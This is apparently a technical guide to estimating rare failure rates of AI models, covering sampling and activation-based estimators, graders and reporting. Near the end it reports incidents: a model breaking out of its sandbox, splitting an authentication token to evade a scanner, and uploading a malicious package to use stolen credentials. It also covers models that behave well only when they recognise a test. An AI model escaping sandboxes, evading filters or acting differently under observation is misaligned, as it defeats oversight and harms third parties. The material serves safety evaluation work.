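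The straight-line extrapolation was only 31% too high on the first of these tasks. It uses the trend in the failure rate, so it can work even if the amplified model fails in different ways from the original. But in that case it depends on both kinds of failure following the same trend, which isn't guaranteed.

A proposal can also miss a route to failure when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues set up several methods to estimate the rate of highly toxic stories, then reused the same samples with a lower toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate from 4 to 29 in 100,000. Angell and colleagues' method and another proposal-based method gave estimates about 60% too low, because their proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The weighted ensemble's estimates were within 15% of the true rate, because it samples only from the original model. An evaluator who changes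 the grader or its threshold should therefore prepare a new proposal.

### Diagnostics and their blind spots

The most common diagnostic is the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the sampled failures share the total weight:

(Σw)² / Σw²

If 500 failures have equal weights, the effective sample size is 500. If one of them has as much weight as the other 499 together, it is about 4, and the estimate depends mostly on a single answer. A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one is much less informative because the formula includes only failures the evaluator has seen. In the example with routes A and B, the effective sample size is 500, the maximum for 500 failures. Yang and colleagues warn that unseen failures can make the true unevenness of the weights arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high.

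A second check is to repeat the estimate with a different proposal. If the two estimates disagree by more than their intervals allow, at least one proposal has probably missed something. But the estimates can agree and both be wrong. A second proposal that amplified only route B would also give one in a million, which is half the true probability. The evaluator therefore has to compare the failures each proposal found as well, which here would reveal two different routes.

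The evaluator can then pool the samples, using the average of the two proposals' probabilities as q(x) in every weight. With 500 samples from each proposal, there are about 250 failures by each route, each with a weight of 4 in a million, and the estimate is the correct 2 in a million. But two proposals can also miss the same failures, as happened with the two importance-sampling estimates in the coding task. The standard check for methods like that of Dorman and colleagues has the same limitation. It compares several independent runs, which can agree perfectly even if they have all missed the rare event.

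The third check is to compare the method with plain sampling on failures that are common enough to count. This can expose a faulty grader, a mistake in the weights or a poor proposal. But the failures that remain at very low rates may be of a different kind, so a method can pass this check and still be wrong about them. In the coding task where importance sampling was 60 to 80 times too low at a failure rate of 0.012%, Reichherzer and colleagues had also tested an earlier stage of the same fine-tuning, when the failure rate was 0.4%. The two estimates at that stage were only 1.3 and 1.6 times the direct count, and 90% of the directly counted failures were programs that also appeared in the amplified samples.

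Plain sampling at the low rate can still catch large underestimates, even when it produces too few failures to measure the rate precisely. In that task, the lower of the two estimates implied about 0.2 failures in 100,000 plain samples, while the direct count implied 12. Smaller errors at lower rates are much harder to catch this way. Distinguishing 1 in a million from 2 in a million, as in the example with routes A and B, would take roughly 10 million samples.

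## Estimates from a model's internal activations

Importance sampling and splitting have to produce failures to estimate how often they happen. For some systems that is practically impossible, even though the failure rate is easy to work out. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits (256 in this case) and is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. If an output counts as a failure when it starts with 100 zeros, finding a failure would take about 10³⁰ attempts, and nobody knows how to build a proposal distribution that makes such outputs common. But anyone who recognises the hash function inside the model can treat each output bit as a fair coin flip, which gives a failure rate of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹.

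*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until its inputs indicate that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on newspaper articles may not trigger the bad behaviour, because the model can detect other inconsistencies, such as the wrong president. Hilton suggests randomising the details, so that a tiny fraction of the articles look genuine by luck. Suppose three neurons each respond to one detail, and the model misbehaves only when all three are active. An evaluator can use ordinary samples to measure how often each neuron is active. If each is active on one input in 1,000, independently of the others, the failure rate is one in a billion. The evaluator can calculate this without ever seeing all three active together.

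This estimate assumes the neurons activate independently, and it can be far too low if they don't. If the third neuron is always active when the other two are, the true rate is one in a million, 1,000 times the estimate. A few thousand samples would almost never include an input that activates even the first two together, so they would not reveal the dependence.

To help remove the failure, developers could also train the model to lower its estimated failure rate, as Wu and Hilton point out. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause the failure and train on them. With an estimate based on activations, they could train the model even if the search found no such inputs.

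### Four methods on three small transformers

Wu and Hilton ran the first direct test of this idea on small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers. The models always output the token with the highest score, or logit, and a "failure" meant outputting a chosen target token. The inputs came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, English words and fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently.

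Wu and Hilton measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, though two of the models had fewer than 256 such tokens for hexadecimal strings. Each method had a budget of about 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

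**Gaussian logit difference** is the simple baseline described earlier, a Gaussian fitted to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. In practice, Wu and Hilton put the gap's mean μ and standard deviation σ into a formula with the same shape as a Gaussian density:

exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c

They chose the constants a, b, c and ε to give the smallest error on target tokens whose true rates they already knew.

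According to Hilton, **quadratic logit decomposition** came about because a Gaussian fitted to the logits did not capture their tails well. The method records the activations just before the model computes its logits. It whitens them, which means transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then splits each set of activations into a part along one direction and a remainder. It treats the two parts as independent and pairs every first part with every remainder. With 65,536 samples, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the fraction that would make the model output the target token. Sorting the first parts makes it possible to compute this fraction without checking every combination.

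The chosen direction points to the shortest whitened activation that produces the target token. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the most probable failure, which is the point that engineers' reliability methods expand around. Pairing helps most when the two parts contribute equally to the failure. In an idealised Gaussian example with equal contributions, about 32,000 samples are enough to detect a one-in-a-billion event. If only one part matters, pairing gains nothing and the evaluator still needs about a billion samples.

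The other two methods use importance sampling on the inputs. **Independent-token importance sampling** raises the probability of tokens that tend to increase the target's logit, separately at each position. **Random-walk importance sampling** starts from a random input and repeatedly changes one token, favouring inputs with a high target logit, so it can find tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

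### The Itakura–Saito loss and the results

Ordinary squared error is useless for comparing these methods, because every estimate near zero has a tiny squared error. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead. For a true rate p and an estimate q, it is

p/q − log(p/q) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so a tenfold underestimate gives the same loss at one in a billion as at one in 100,000. Underestimates are penalized more than overestimates. The loss is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. For errors of a factor of 1,000, it is 992 for an underestimate and 5.9 for an overestimate.

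Despite this asymmetry, deliberately exaggerating the estimate does not reduce the expected loss. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the estimate is the mean of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities. If the true rate is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a billion, the best estimate is about 5 in a million. Under squared error in the logarithm, the best estimate would be one in 10 million, which is 50 times lower.

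An estimate of exactly zero has an infinite loss, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed each estimate x into axᶜ + b before scoring it, choosing a, b and c separately for each method and distribution to minimise the loss on the known rates. They scored each token using constants fitted to the other tokens. The Gaussian method has four constants of its own, which they used instead of this transformation. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions (lower is better).

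| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant estimate | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent-token importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The Gaussian did barely better than giving every token the same rate, because the mean and standard deviation of the gap are weak predictors of which tokens are rarer than others. A token with a rate of one in 100,000 and one with a rate of one in a billion can have similar typical gaps and differ only in how often an unusual input closes them. Thin Gaussian tails alone don't explain the poor score, because the fitted constants correct for consistent underestimation. If a method's raw estimates were always 1,000 times too low, the fit would multiply them all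 by 1,000 and the score would not suffer.

Importance sampling did best on average, but on the largest model even the better of its two versions had an average loss of 1.48, slightly more than if it had overestimated every token's probability tenfold. Results also varied a lot between distributions. On the four-layer model, quadratic logit decomposition did worse than the Gaussian on three of the eight. Using many more samples reduced its loss, but the loss levelled off above that of importance sampling. Sampling noise would have kept shrinking, so Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to the assumption that the two parts are independent.

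### A loss that stays finite at zero

Parulekar and Liu object to fitting constants on known answers, because an evaluator who knew the true rates would not need the estimates. They score the raw estimates instead, using a loss that stays finite at zero. For each value t between the truth p and the estimate q, it takes the distance from t to p, multiplies it by

(t + ε)^(−α)

and adds up the results in an integral. The small constant ε keeps the multiplier finite when t is zero. The exponent α sets how much worse underestimates are than overestimates, because a higher α gives more weight to values near zero. After rescaling, so that errors at different rates count about equally, the costs of a tenfold error with a negligible ε are:

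| α | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.4 |

The middle row is the Itakura–Saito loss, which is the special case with α = 2 and ε = 0.

The loss from a zero estimate is finite but can be very large. With α = 2 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, estimating zero gives a loss of about 3 million for a one-in-a-million event and about 3,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. The average loss of a method that often returns zero therefore depends heavily on ε. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the comparisons between methods that rarely return zero were mostly stable.

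### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also propose an estimator that applies splitting to activations instead of text. It starts with 2,000 whitened activations from real inputs and measures how far the target's logit is above or below the highest other logit. At each level, it keeps the best 40% and copies them until there are 2,000 again. It then moves each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level already reached. With 40% surviving each level, a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 levels.

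The random steps need a distribution that says which activations are plausible. Parulekar and Liu use a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom for each whitened coordinate, and treat the coordinates as independent. They tested the method on Wu and Hilton's models and distributions. On the four-layer model, the average losses were:

| Method | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
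| Splitting in activation space | 28 | 4,500 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 47 | 860 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 380 | 280,000 |
| Independent-token importance sampling | 710 | 540,000 |

Importance sampling went from best to worst because it often found no input that produced the rarest tokens and so returned zero. Wu and Hilton's fitted constants had replaced those zeros with reasonable values. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved its results.

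Which of the two activation methods ranks higher depends on the loss parameter α. Splitting had less bias overall but made some severe underestimates, which the loss with α = 2 penalizes heavily. Quadratic logit decomposition mainly overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens, and the same loss penalizes overestimates only lightly.

The method's overestimates arise because whitening makes activations uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. Suppose each of the two parts is zero on most inputs, but on one input in 1,000 it is +10 or −10 with equal probability. The model fails only when both are +10. If the two parts are never nonzero on the same input, the model never fails, but treating them as independent gives a failure rate of one in 4 million. If they are always nonzero on the same inputs, with independent signs, the true rate is one in 4,000, so the one-in-4-million estimate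 is 1,000 times too low. The correlation is zero in both cases. Parulekar and Liu found mainly overestimates on these small models, but the method could underestimate failure rates in other models.

Splitting replaces this assumption with another, the fitted distribution of activations, and here a Gaussian did very badly. Parulekar and Liu ran the method on the two-layer model for 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs, and counted estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. The default Student's t gave one such estimate. A Student's t with 10 degrees of freedom, which has thinner tails, gave six, and a Gaussian gave 11. A Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom gave none. The choice made much less difference for the two other input distributions they checked, so a Gaussian is not always this harmful, but the evaluator would not have known in advance which case applied.

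The true rates in this benchmark are also uncertain. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured rate has a relative standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer consistently beat quadratic logit decomposition, even with α = 1.5. Splitting's advantage was mostly on the rarer tokens, and it took 300 to 400 times as long per token.

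Both activation methods can also count combinations of activations that no actual text produces. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with tests on real inputs, not as a safety certificate.

### Cumulants beyond the Gaussian

Both methods use only the last layer and still need samples from the model. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that follows a distribution through every layer without running the network on any inputs. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function such as ReLU to each result.

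The Alignment Research Center's earlier sketch used only a Gaussian at each layer. Wu and colleagues add terms based on cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution's shape. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth is related to the weight of the tails. A Gaussian's cumulants are all zero after the second, so nonzero values there describe how a distribution differs from a Gaussian.

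For example, a gamma distribution with a skewness of 0.1 looks almost exactly like a Gaussian on a plot, but its probability of a value more than 5 standard deviations above the mean is about 1.6 in a million. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives 0.29 in a million, which is 5.7 times too low. Adding the term for the third cumulant raises the estimate to 0.88 in a million, which is still too low by a factor of 1.9.

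Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the input distribution. It uses an exact formula to update them after each multiplication by weights. For ReLU and similar functions, it approximates the update with the first terms of a polynomial series. It then estimates the mean of the output. To estimate the probability of a rare event, Wu and colleagues make the last function equal to 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean of the output is the probability that this input exceeds 3.

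In tests on random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, cumulant propagation tracked cumulants up to the third. The same amount of computation would allow 5,695 plain samples, too few to reliably detect events rarer than about 1.8 in 10,000. For events 100 times rarer than that, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30%. It beat every alternative tested until the probability fell to roughly 2 in 100 million.

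One alternative was a Gaussian with its mean and variance estimated from samples. Calculating them by cumulant propagation instead made little difference, so most of the Gaussian's error came from leaving out the third and higher cumulants. Adding a third cumulant estimated from samples made the estimates more accurate, and calculating all three cumulants by propagation improved them further.

For the rarest events, none of the methods did much better than always guessing zero. An estimate 1,000 times too low has almost the same relative error as an estimate of zero, so this comparison cannot show whether a method got the order of magnitude right.

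Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the squared error in the mean output shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons per layer and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. The proof covers polynomial functions, and experiments with ReLU were consistent with it. If the required error is small enough, the fastest version of the method reduces the computation needed, compared with sampling, by a factor proportional to n.

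The advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. With 256 neurons per layer, the faster versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight layers, they started to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Sampling does not become less accurate with depth.

### From random networks to deployed models

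These guarantees apply to networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Random weights mix many activations, which keeps the sums close to Gaussian and the higher cumulants small. Training, however, selects weights because they do something unusual, and the Alignment Research Center warns that treating a trained network as random would give a "terrible estimate" of its probability of catastrophic behaviour. Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part produced by training and a random remainder. They expect this to require information about how training went, and they leave the method to future work.

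Trained networks can also use the same information in several layers. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The next layer computes it again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the true probability of a 1 is 100%. A method that describes one layer at a time and cannot work out the function treats the results as independent coin flips and estimates 50%. Wrongly treating several conditions for a rare failure as independent could change the estimate by many orders of magnitude, as with the three neurons in Hilton's example.

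Cumulant propagation is also hard to apply to real inputs, because it needs a formula for the input distribution and developers usually have only a collection of prompts. The Gaussian logit difference and quadratic logit decomposition need only samples, and Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that they could be applied to other input distributions without modification. Neither was tested on natural conversations in the work described here.

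The failures in these tests were single tokens, which a developer could block. Serious failures are more likely to develop over a long answer or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton suggest formally defining such failures by using another model as a grader. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains a bug. The model and the grader can then be treated as one larger network, but an estimator would have to track the activations of both through every token. It would also reproduce the grader's mistakes, so even a perfect estimate of how often the grader reports a failure would leave out any kind of harmful action that the grader can never recognise.

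The general problem is at least NP-hard, so no method can be both fast and accurate for every network unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt. The Alignment Research Center is aiming only for estimates good enough to detect a model that sometimes causes harm deliberately. It argues that training must have used some information to produce such a model, so an estimator with the same information should be able to detect the danger. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for a trained language model. In October 2025, Hilton said that importance sampling still outperformed methods based on activations, and that his team had switched to studying simpler random networks to work out the theory.

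## Checking and reporting a tail estimate

An evaluator can follow six steps to produce a tail estimate that others can check: define the failure and the distribution of uses, count the failures and the independent tests, choose a method, test that method, add the errors it leaves out, and report the result. It is best to settle the definition and the method before seeing any estimates, because the evaluator may otherwise be tempted to keep the lowest one. If four unbiased methods have independent errors with a standard deviation of one power of ten, the lowest estimate is typically about ten times too low.

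### Defining the failure and counting the tests

The definition has to specify whether one use is a message, a conversation or a complete run by an AI agent, and it has to include the grader's cut-off. Angell and colleagues used a grader that gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 and 1 as harmful. Counting 0.5 as well would raise the failure rate for the same answers, unless no answer scored 0.5.

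The choice of which uses to count can matter even more. Anthropic (2026) disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Three turned up in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. These three involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. After finding a fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million of these transcripts. Neither figure estimates the rate for customers, most of whom never ask Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

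Four of the seven runs attempted the same evaluation and attacked the same target. They are closer to one independent failure than to four, for the same reason that related tests have a small effective sample size.

### Choosing a method

The best method depends mainly on what data the evaluator has.

| Data | Method | Main assumption | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | Rule of three, or conservative Bayesian inference | Tests are independent draws from real use | Bound is usually well above the true rate, but too low if tests are related or leave out dangerous uses |
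| A few failures | Clopper–Pearson bound or exact posterior | The same | The same |
| Many queries with measured elicitation probabilities | Straight-line fit to the highest scores | The tail stays straight, and the test set has every important kind of query | Often too high if the tail is straight or flattens; too low if a dangerous kind of query is missing |
| Output probabilities from the model and a proposal | Importance sampling, with at least two proposals | The proposals reach every important route to failure | Usually too low if they miss one |
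| Internal activations | Quadratic logit decomposition, or splitting in activation space | The parts are independent, or the fitted distribution of activations is right | Decomposition was mostly too high on small models; splitting was sometimes far too low |

An evaluator with several kinds of data can use simpler methods to check more complex ones, for example plain sampling to check importance sampling. The evaluator should also report the upper bound from direct tests next to an importance-sampling estimate, since the bound does not depend on the proposal distribution.

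Access to activations also makes it easier to build a proposal. Angell and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's activations on unsafe and safe examples, then added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote. This made harmful answers more common without further training. They could also blend in the original model's token probabilities, so that every answer the original model could give remained possible.

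A Laplace approximation is acceptable when there are many failures, the values of interest are within about two standard deviations of the peak, and an exact calculation is impractical. After 100 failures in a very large number of tests, a Gaussian fitted to the failure rate gives a 95% upper bound that is only 1.4% too low. The same Gaussian gives a 2.3% probability that the rate is more than two standard deviations above the peak, but the correct figure with a flat prior is 3.5%. This relative error grows further into the tail.

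For a single failure rate, software can calculate the exact answer just as easily, so the approximation is more useful in models with several unknowns. An evaluator can fit it on two scales, such as the rate and its logarithm, and reject it if the two fits lead to different decisions, as they could in the three-failure example. Fits that agree can still both be inaccurate, because each uses only the curvature at a peak.

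### Back-testing

In a back-test, the evaluator hides most of the data, forecasts it from the rest and compares the forecast with the actual values. For example, an evaluator who has measured elicitation probabilities for 100,000 queries could fit the tail to 1,000 of them, forecast the highest probability among the other 99,000, and then repeat this with other sets of 1,000.

The split between fitting and test data should resemble the real forecast. An evaluator who wants to forecast next year's failures should fit the model to older queries and test its forecasts on newer ones. All rewordings of one request should stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the evaluator is partly forecasting queries they have already seen.

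The back-test should also extrapolate by the same factor as the real forecast, but this is often impossible. In the example above, the forecast covers a set 99 times as large as the one used for the fit. A real forecast from 100,000 queries to a billion extrapolates by a factor of 10,000, and back-testing that factor on the same 100,000 queries would leave only ten for the fit.

Underestimates need a separate score, because average error can hide them. Suppose method A is too high by a factor of 2 in eight back-tests out of ten and too low by a factor of 100 in the other two, while method B is always too high by a factor of 5. The average absolute error, in powers of ten, is 0.64 for A and 0.70 for B, so A looks slightly better even though only A underestimates the risk. The Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, averages 19 for A and 0.8 for B.

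Parulekar and Liu recommend choosing a method based on how much harm each kind of error would do. An underestimate can leave a real danger unnoticed, while an overestimate can cause false alarms or lead auditors to look in the wrong place. They suggest that a method that tends to overestimate may be better for auditing catastrophic risks. Their loss function can also give rarer events more weight, so that a method can't score well on average by being accurate only on the more common failures.

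Back-tests can also provide a safety margin. Suppose an evaluator has made 19 earlier forecasts in similar situations and knows how each turned out. If the new forecast is no different in kind from these, there is a 1 in 20 chance that it will be too low by a larger factor than any of the 19. Multiplying the new forecast by the largest of those factors therefore gives a 95% upper bound. This needs 19 separate forecasts. Splitting one data set 19 times is not enough, because a kind of query missing from the data is missing from every split.

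### Grader error

Suppose a system's true failure rate is one in a million, and its grader catches every failure but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 safe outputs. In a million outputs, the grader flags about 1,000 safe ones and one real failure. The measured failure rate is about 1,001 in a million, roughly 1,000 times the true rate.

Subtracting the expected number of false flags does not solve this, because the actual number varies by about 32 from one set of a million outputs to the next, far more than a single real failure. The evaluator would need about a billion outputs to shrink the random error to the size of the true rate, and would also have to know the grader's false-flag rate to within 0.1% of its value.

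Checking the flagged outputs works better, and people can read 1,000 of them. A second automated grader with the same error rate would wrongly confirm roughly one of the 1,000 if its mistakes were independent of the first grader's. The measured rate would still be twice the true rate. If both graders misjudge the same outputs, the second one helps much less.

Missed failures are harder to find, because a reviewer would have to search nearly a million unflagged outputs. Evaluators can instead plant known failures and count how many the grader catches. Known incidents provided a similar check on Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Catching four out of four shows with 95% confidence only that the search catches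 at least 47% of such incidents. The true figure could be below that if the known incidents were easier to find than others.

A grader may also be least accurate on the most serious failures. In its written reasoning during the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on this transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the written reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. An evaluator who had measured the monitor's accuracy on planted failures without such reasoning would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on this transcript.

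### Doubt about the model itself

A calculated probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula in which A means that the argument is sound:

P(failure) = P(failure, given A) × P(A) + P(failure, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an evaluator estimates a failure rate of one in a million. They think there is a 1% chance that the estimate rests on a wrong statistical model, and that the rate would then be 1 in 1,000. The overall rate is

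0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001099

or about 11 in a million. About 91% of this comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If a better calculation under the same model lowered the estimate to one in a billion, the overall rate would still be 10 in a million.

The overall rate is an average of two very different cases. In a billion uses, the system would fail about 1,000 times if the model is right and about a million times if it is wrong. The average is 11,000, which is not close to either, so the evaluator should report both cases and their probabilities.

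In Ord and colleagues' example, a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability rises to just over one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist's spoken estimate of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. The same is true of the probability a Gaussian gives for an event ten standard deviations from its mean.

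To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues start with retractions of biomedical papers. One analysis suggests that if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with serious flaws is probably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

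"Probing the Improbable" recommends considering the theory, the model and the calculation separately. For a forecast from the ten riskiest queries, the theory is extreme value theory, the model is the straight line, and the calculation is the code that fits it. The straight line is the most doubtful of the three. In the original tests by Jones and colleagues, its forecasts for the worst query were often wrong by more than a factor of ten, so assuming only a 1% chance that the model is seriously wrong would be far too optimistic.

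One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as well mean that the true rate is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. In the example, even if the system never failed when the model was wrong, the overall rate would fall only from 1 to 0.99 in a million. The reply is weaker for an estimate that already includes a large safety margin, because a flaw could then easily mean that the true rate is lower.

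A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt about an estimate, although no argument can remove it entirely. If two methods agree and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the overall failure rate falls from 11 to 1.1 in a million. Two methods that share a grader or a set of queries are not independent. If half of each method's 1% chance of being wrong comes from a shared flaw, the overall rate falls only to about 6 in a million.

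Critics can also object that the evaluator made up the 1% chance that the model is wrong and the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if it is. Changing these to 0.1% and 1 in 10,000 gives an overall rate of 1.1 in a million, while 10% and 1 in 100 give about 1,000 in a million. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses risks from AI and the *Challenger* space shuttle, argues that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is itself a choice. That is a good reason to estimate the two numbers, but the evaluator should show how the overall rate changes with them.

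*Big Bang, Low Bar* also considers "Pascal's mugging", the worry that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can block almost anything by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. It answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The worry applies less to failure rates because systems are used so many times.

Direct tests can limit the doubt about a model, which the formula alone does not show. If the failure rate would be 1 in 1,000 were the model wrong, a system with that rate would have only a 0.005% chance of passing 10,000 independent tests, so passing them all practically rules that case out. The worst remaining case is a rate of about 1 in 10,000, because a system with that rate would often pass every test. Even then, the overall rate is only about 1.4 in a million. These conclusions hold only if the tests represent real use.

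### Changed conditions

A failure rate can rise because people start using a system differently. Suppose a system fails 1 in 1,000 times on one kind of request, which makes up 0.01% of all requests, and one in a million times on everything else. The overall rate is 1.1 in a million. If that kind of request grows to 2% of the total, the overall rate rises to 21 in a million, although the system hasn't changed. If an evaluator reports a separate rate for each kind of request, the overall rate is easy to update when usage changes.

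Attackers choose their queries, so an average over ordinary queries does not describe the risk they pose. They can look for wordings that raise the elicitation probability by orders of magnitude, and they can repeat a query many times. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts. The evaluator needs a separate estimate for attackers, with a stated number of attempts and level of skill.

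**Longer runs.** An agent is more likely to fail at some point in a run if it takes more actions. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, about one in 20,000 runs of 50 actions will fail, compared with about one in 200 runs of 5,000 actions. This assumes that the risk per action stays constant, which may be too optimistic. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

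The same report describes failures that OpenAI's tests before internal deployment had missed. In one evaluation, OpenAI told a long-running model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. A sandbox was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up. This model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted the results to GitHub.

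In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a grader that checks one action at a time could miss the failure.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from what it had seen. It recommends that tests match the kinds of task and the length of runs in real use. It also replayed a small set of earlier situations with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only ones OpenAI judged minor. A developer can use a replay like this to check whether it has fixed known problems, but not to estimate the rate of unknown ones.

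**Untested situations.** In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository that most people use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents and had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted limits.

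Anthropic later recreated such an exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These are not failure rates for real use, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic does not know how often the necessary conditions arise in deployment. With a 33% chance of harm when they do arise, a million runs would produce 330 failures if the conditions occur in one run in 1,000, but only about three if they occur in one in 100,000. More simulated runs would make the 33% more precise but would not reduce the much larger uncertainty about how often the conditions arise.

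**Models that recognise tests.** Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in them, but fails 1 in 1,000 times when it does not suspect a test. Its failure rate in testing is 1 in 100,000. If it never suspects a test in real use, its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times higher. The model has a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure, and that result would give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, well below the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would only lower the bound further.

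A test can also overestimate the probability of harm. In every harmful run of the recreated exercise, the model correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. Such a model might behave better in a situation it recognised as real. But the original incidents show that a model can mistake a real system for a simulated one.

Evaluators can test whether realism affects the failure rate by changing the evidence that the environment is real and rerunning the model. Anthropic did this from several points in the Mythos 5 transcript. Clearer evidence that the environment was real had little effect on the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If small changes in realism alter the failure rate, the evaluator should report the range instead of a single figure.

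### What rules and developers' frameworks require

The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to meet those obligations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on severe risks. Developers who sign the code agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they can give either a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate". They must define their risk tiers in terms of a model's capabilities, and may also include risk estimates. A developer can therefore follow the code without calculating a failure rate.

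Several other commitments in the code are closely related to the checks above:

- **Safety margin.** Developers must allow for uncertainty in their assessments. The code's examples include how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, which a record of back-tests would show.
- **Assumptions.** They must explain their assumptions about how people will use the model, and list foreseeable conditions under which their case for its safety would no longer hold.
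- **Quality of tests.** Evaluations need internal and external validity. For internal validity, the code mentions large enough samples, statistical power and avoiding bias in labelling. For external validity, it mentions documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.
- **Examples.** Developers must supply at least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This helps others understand the test, but five random outputs will almost never include a rare failure.
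- **Updates.** They must update their report if its justification is seriously undermined, for instance by a serious incident, a near miss or a major change in how people use the model.

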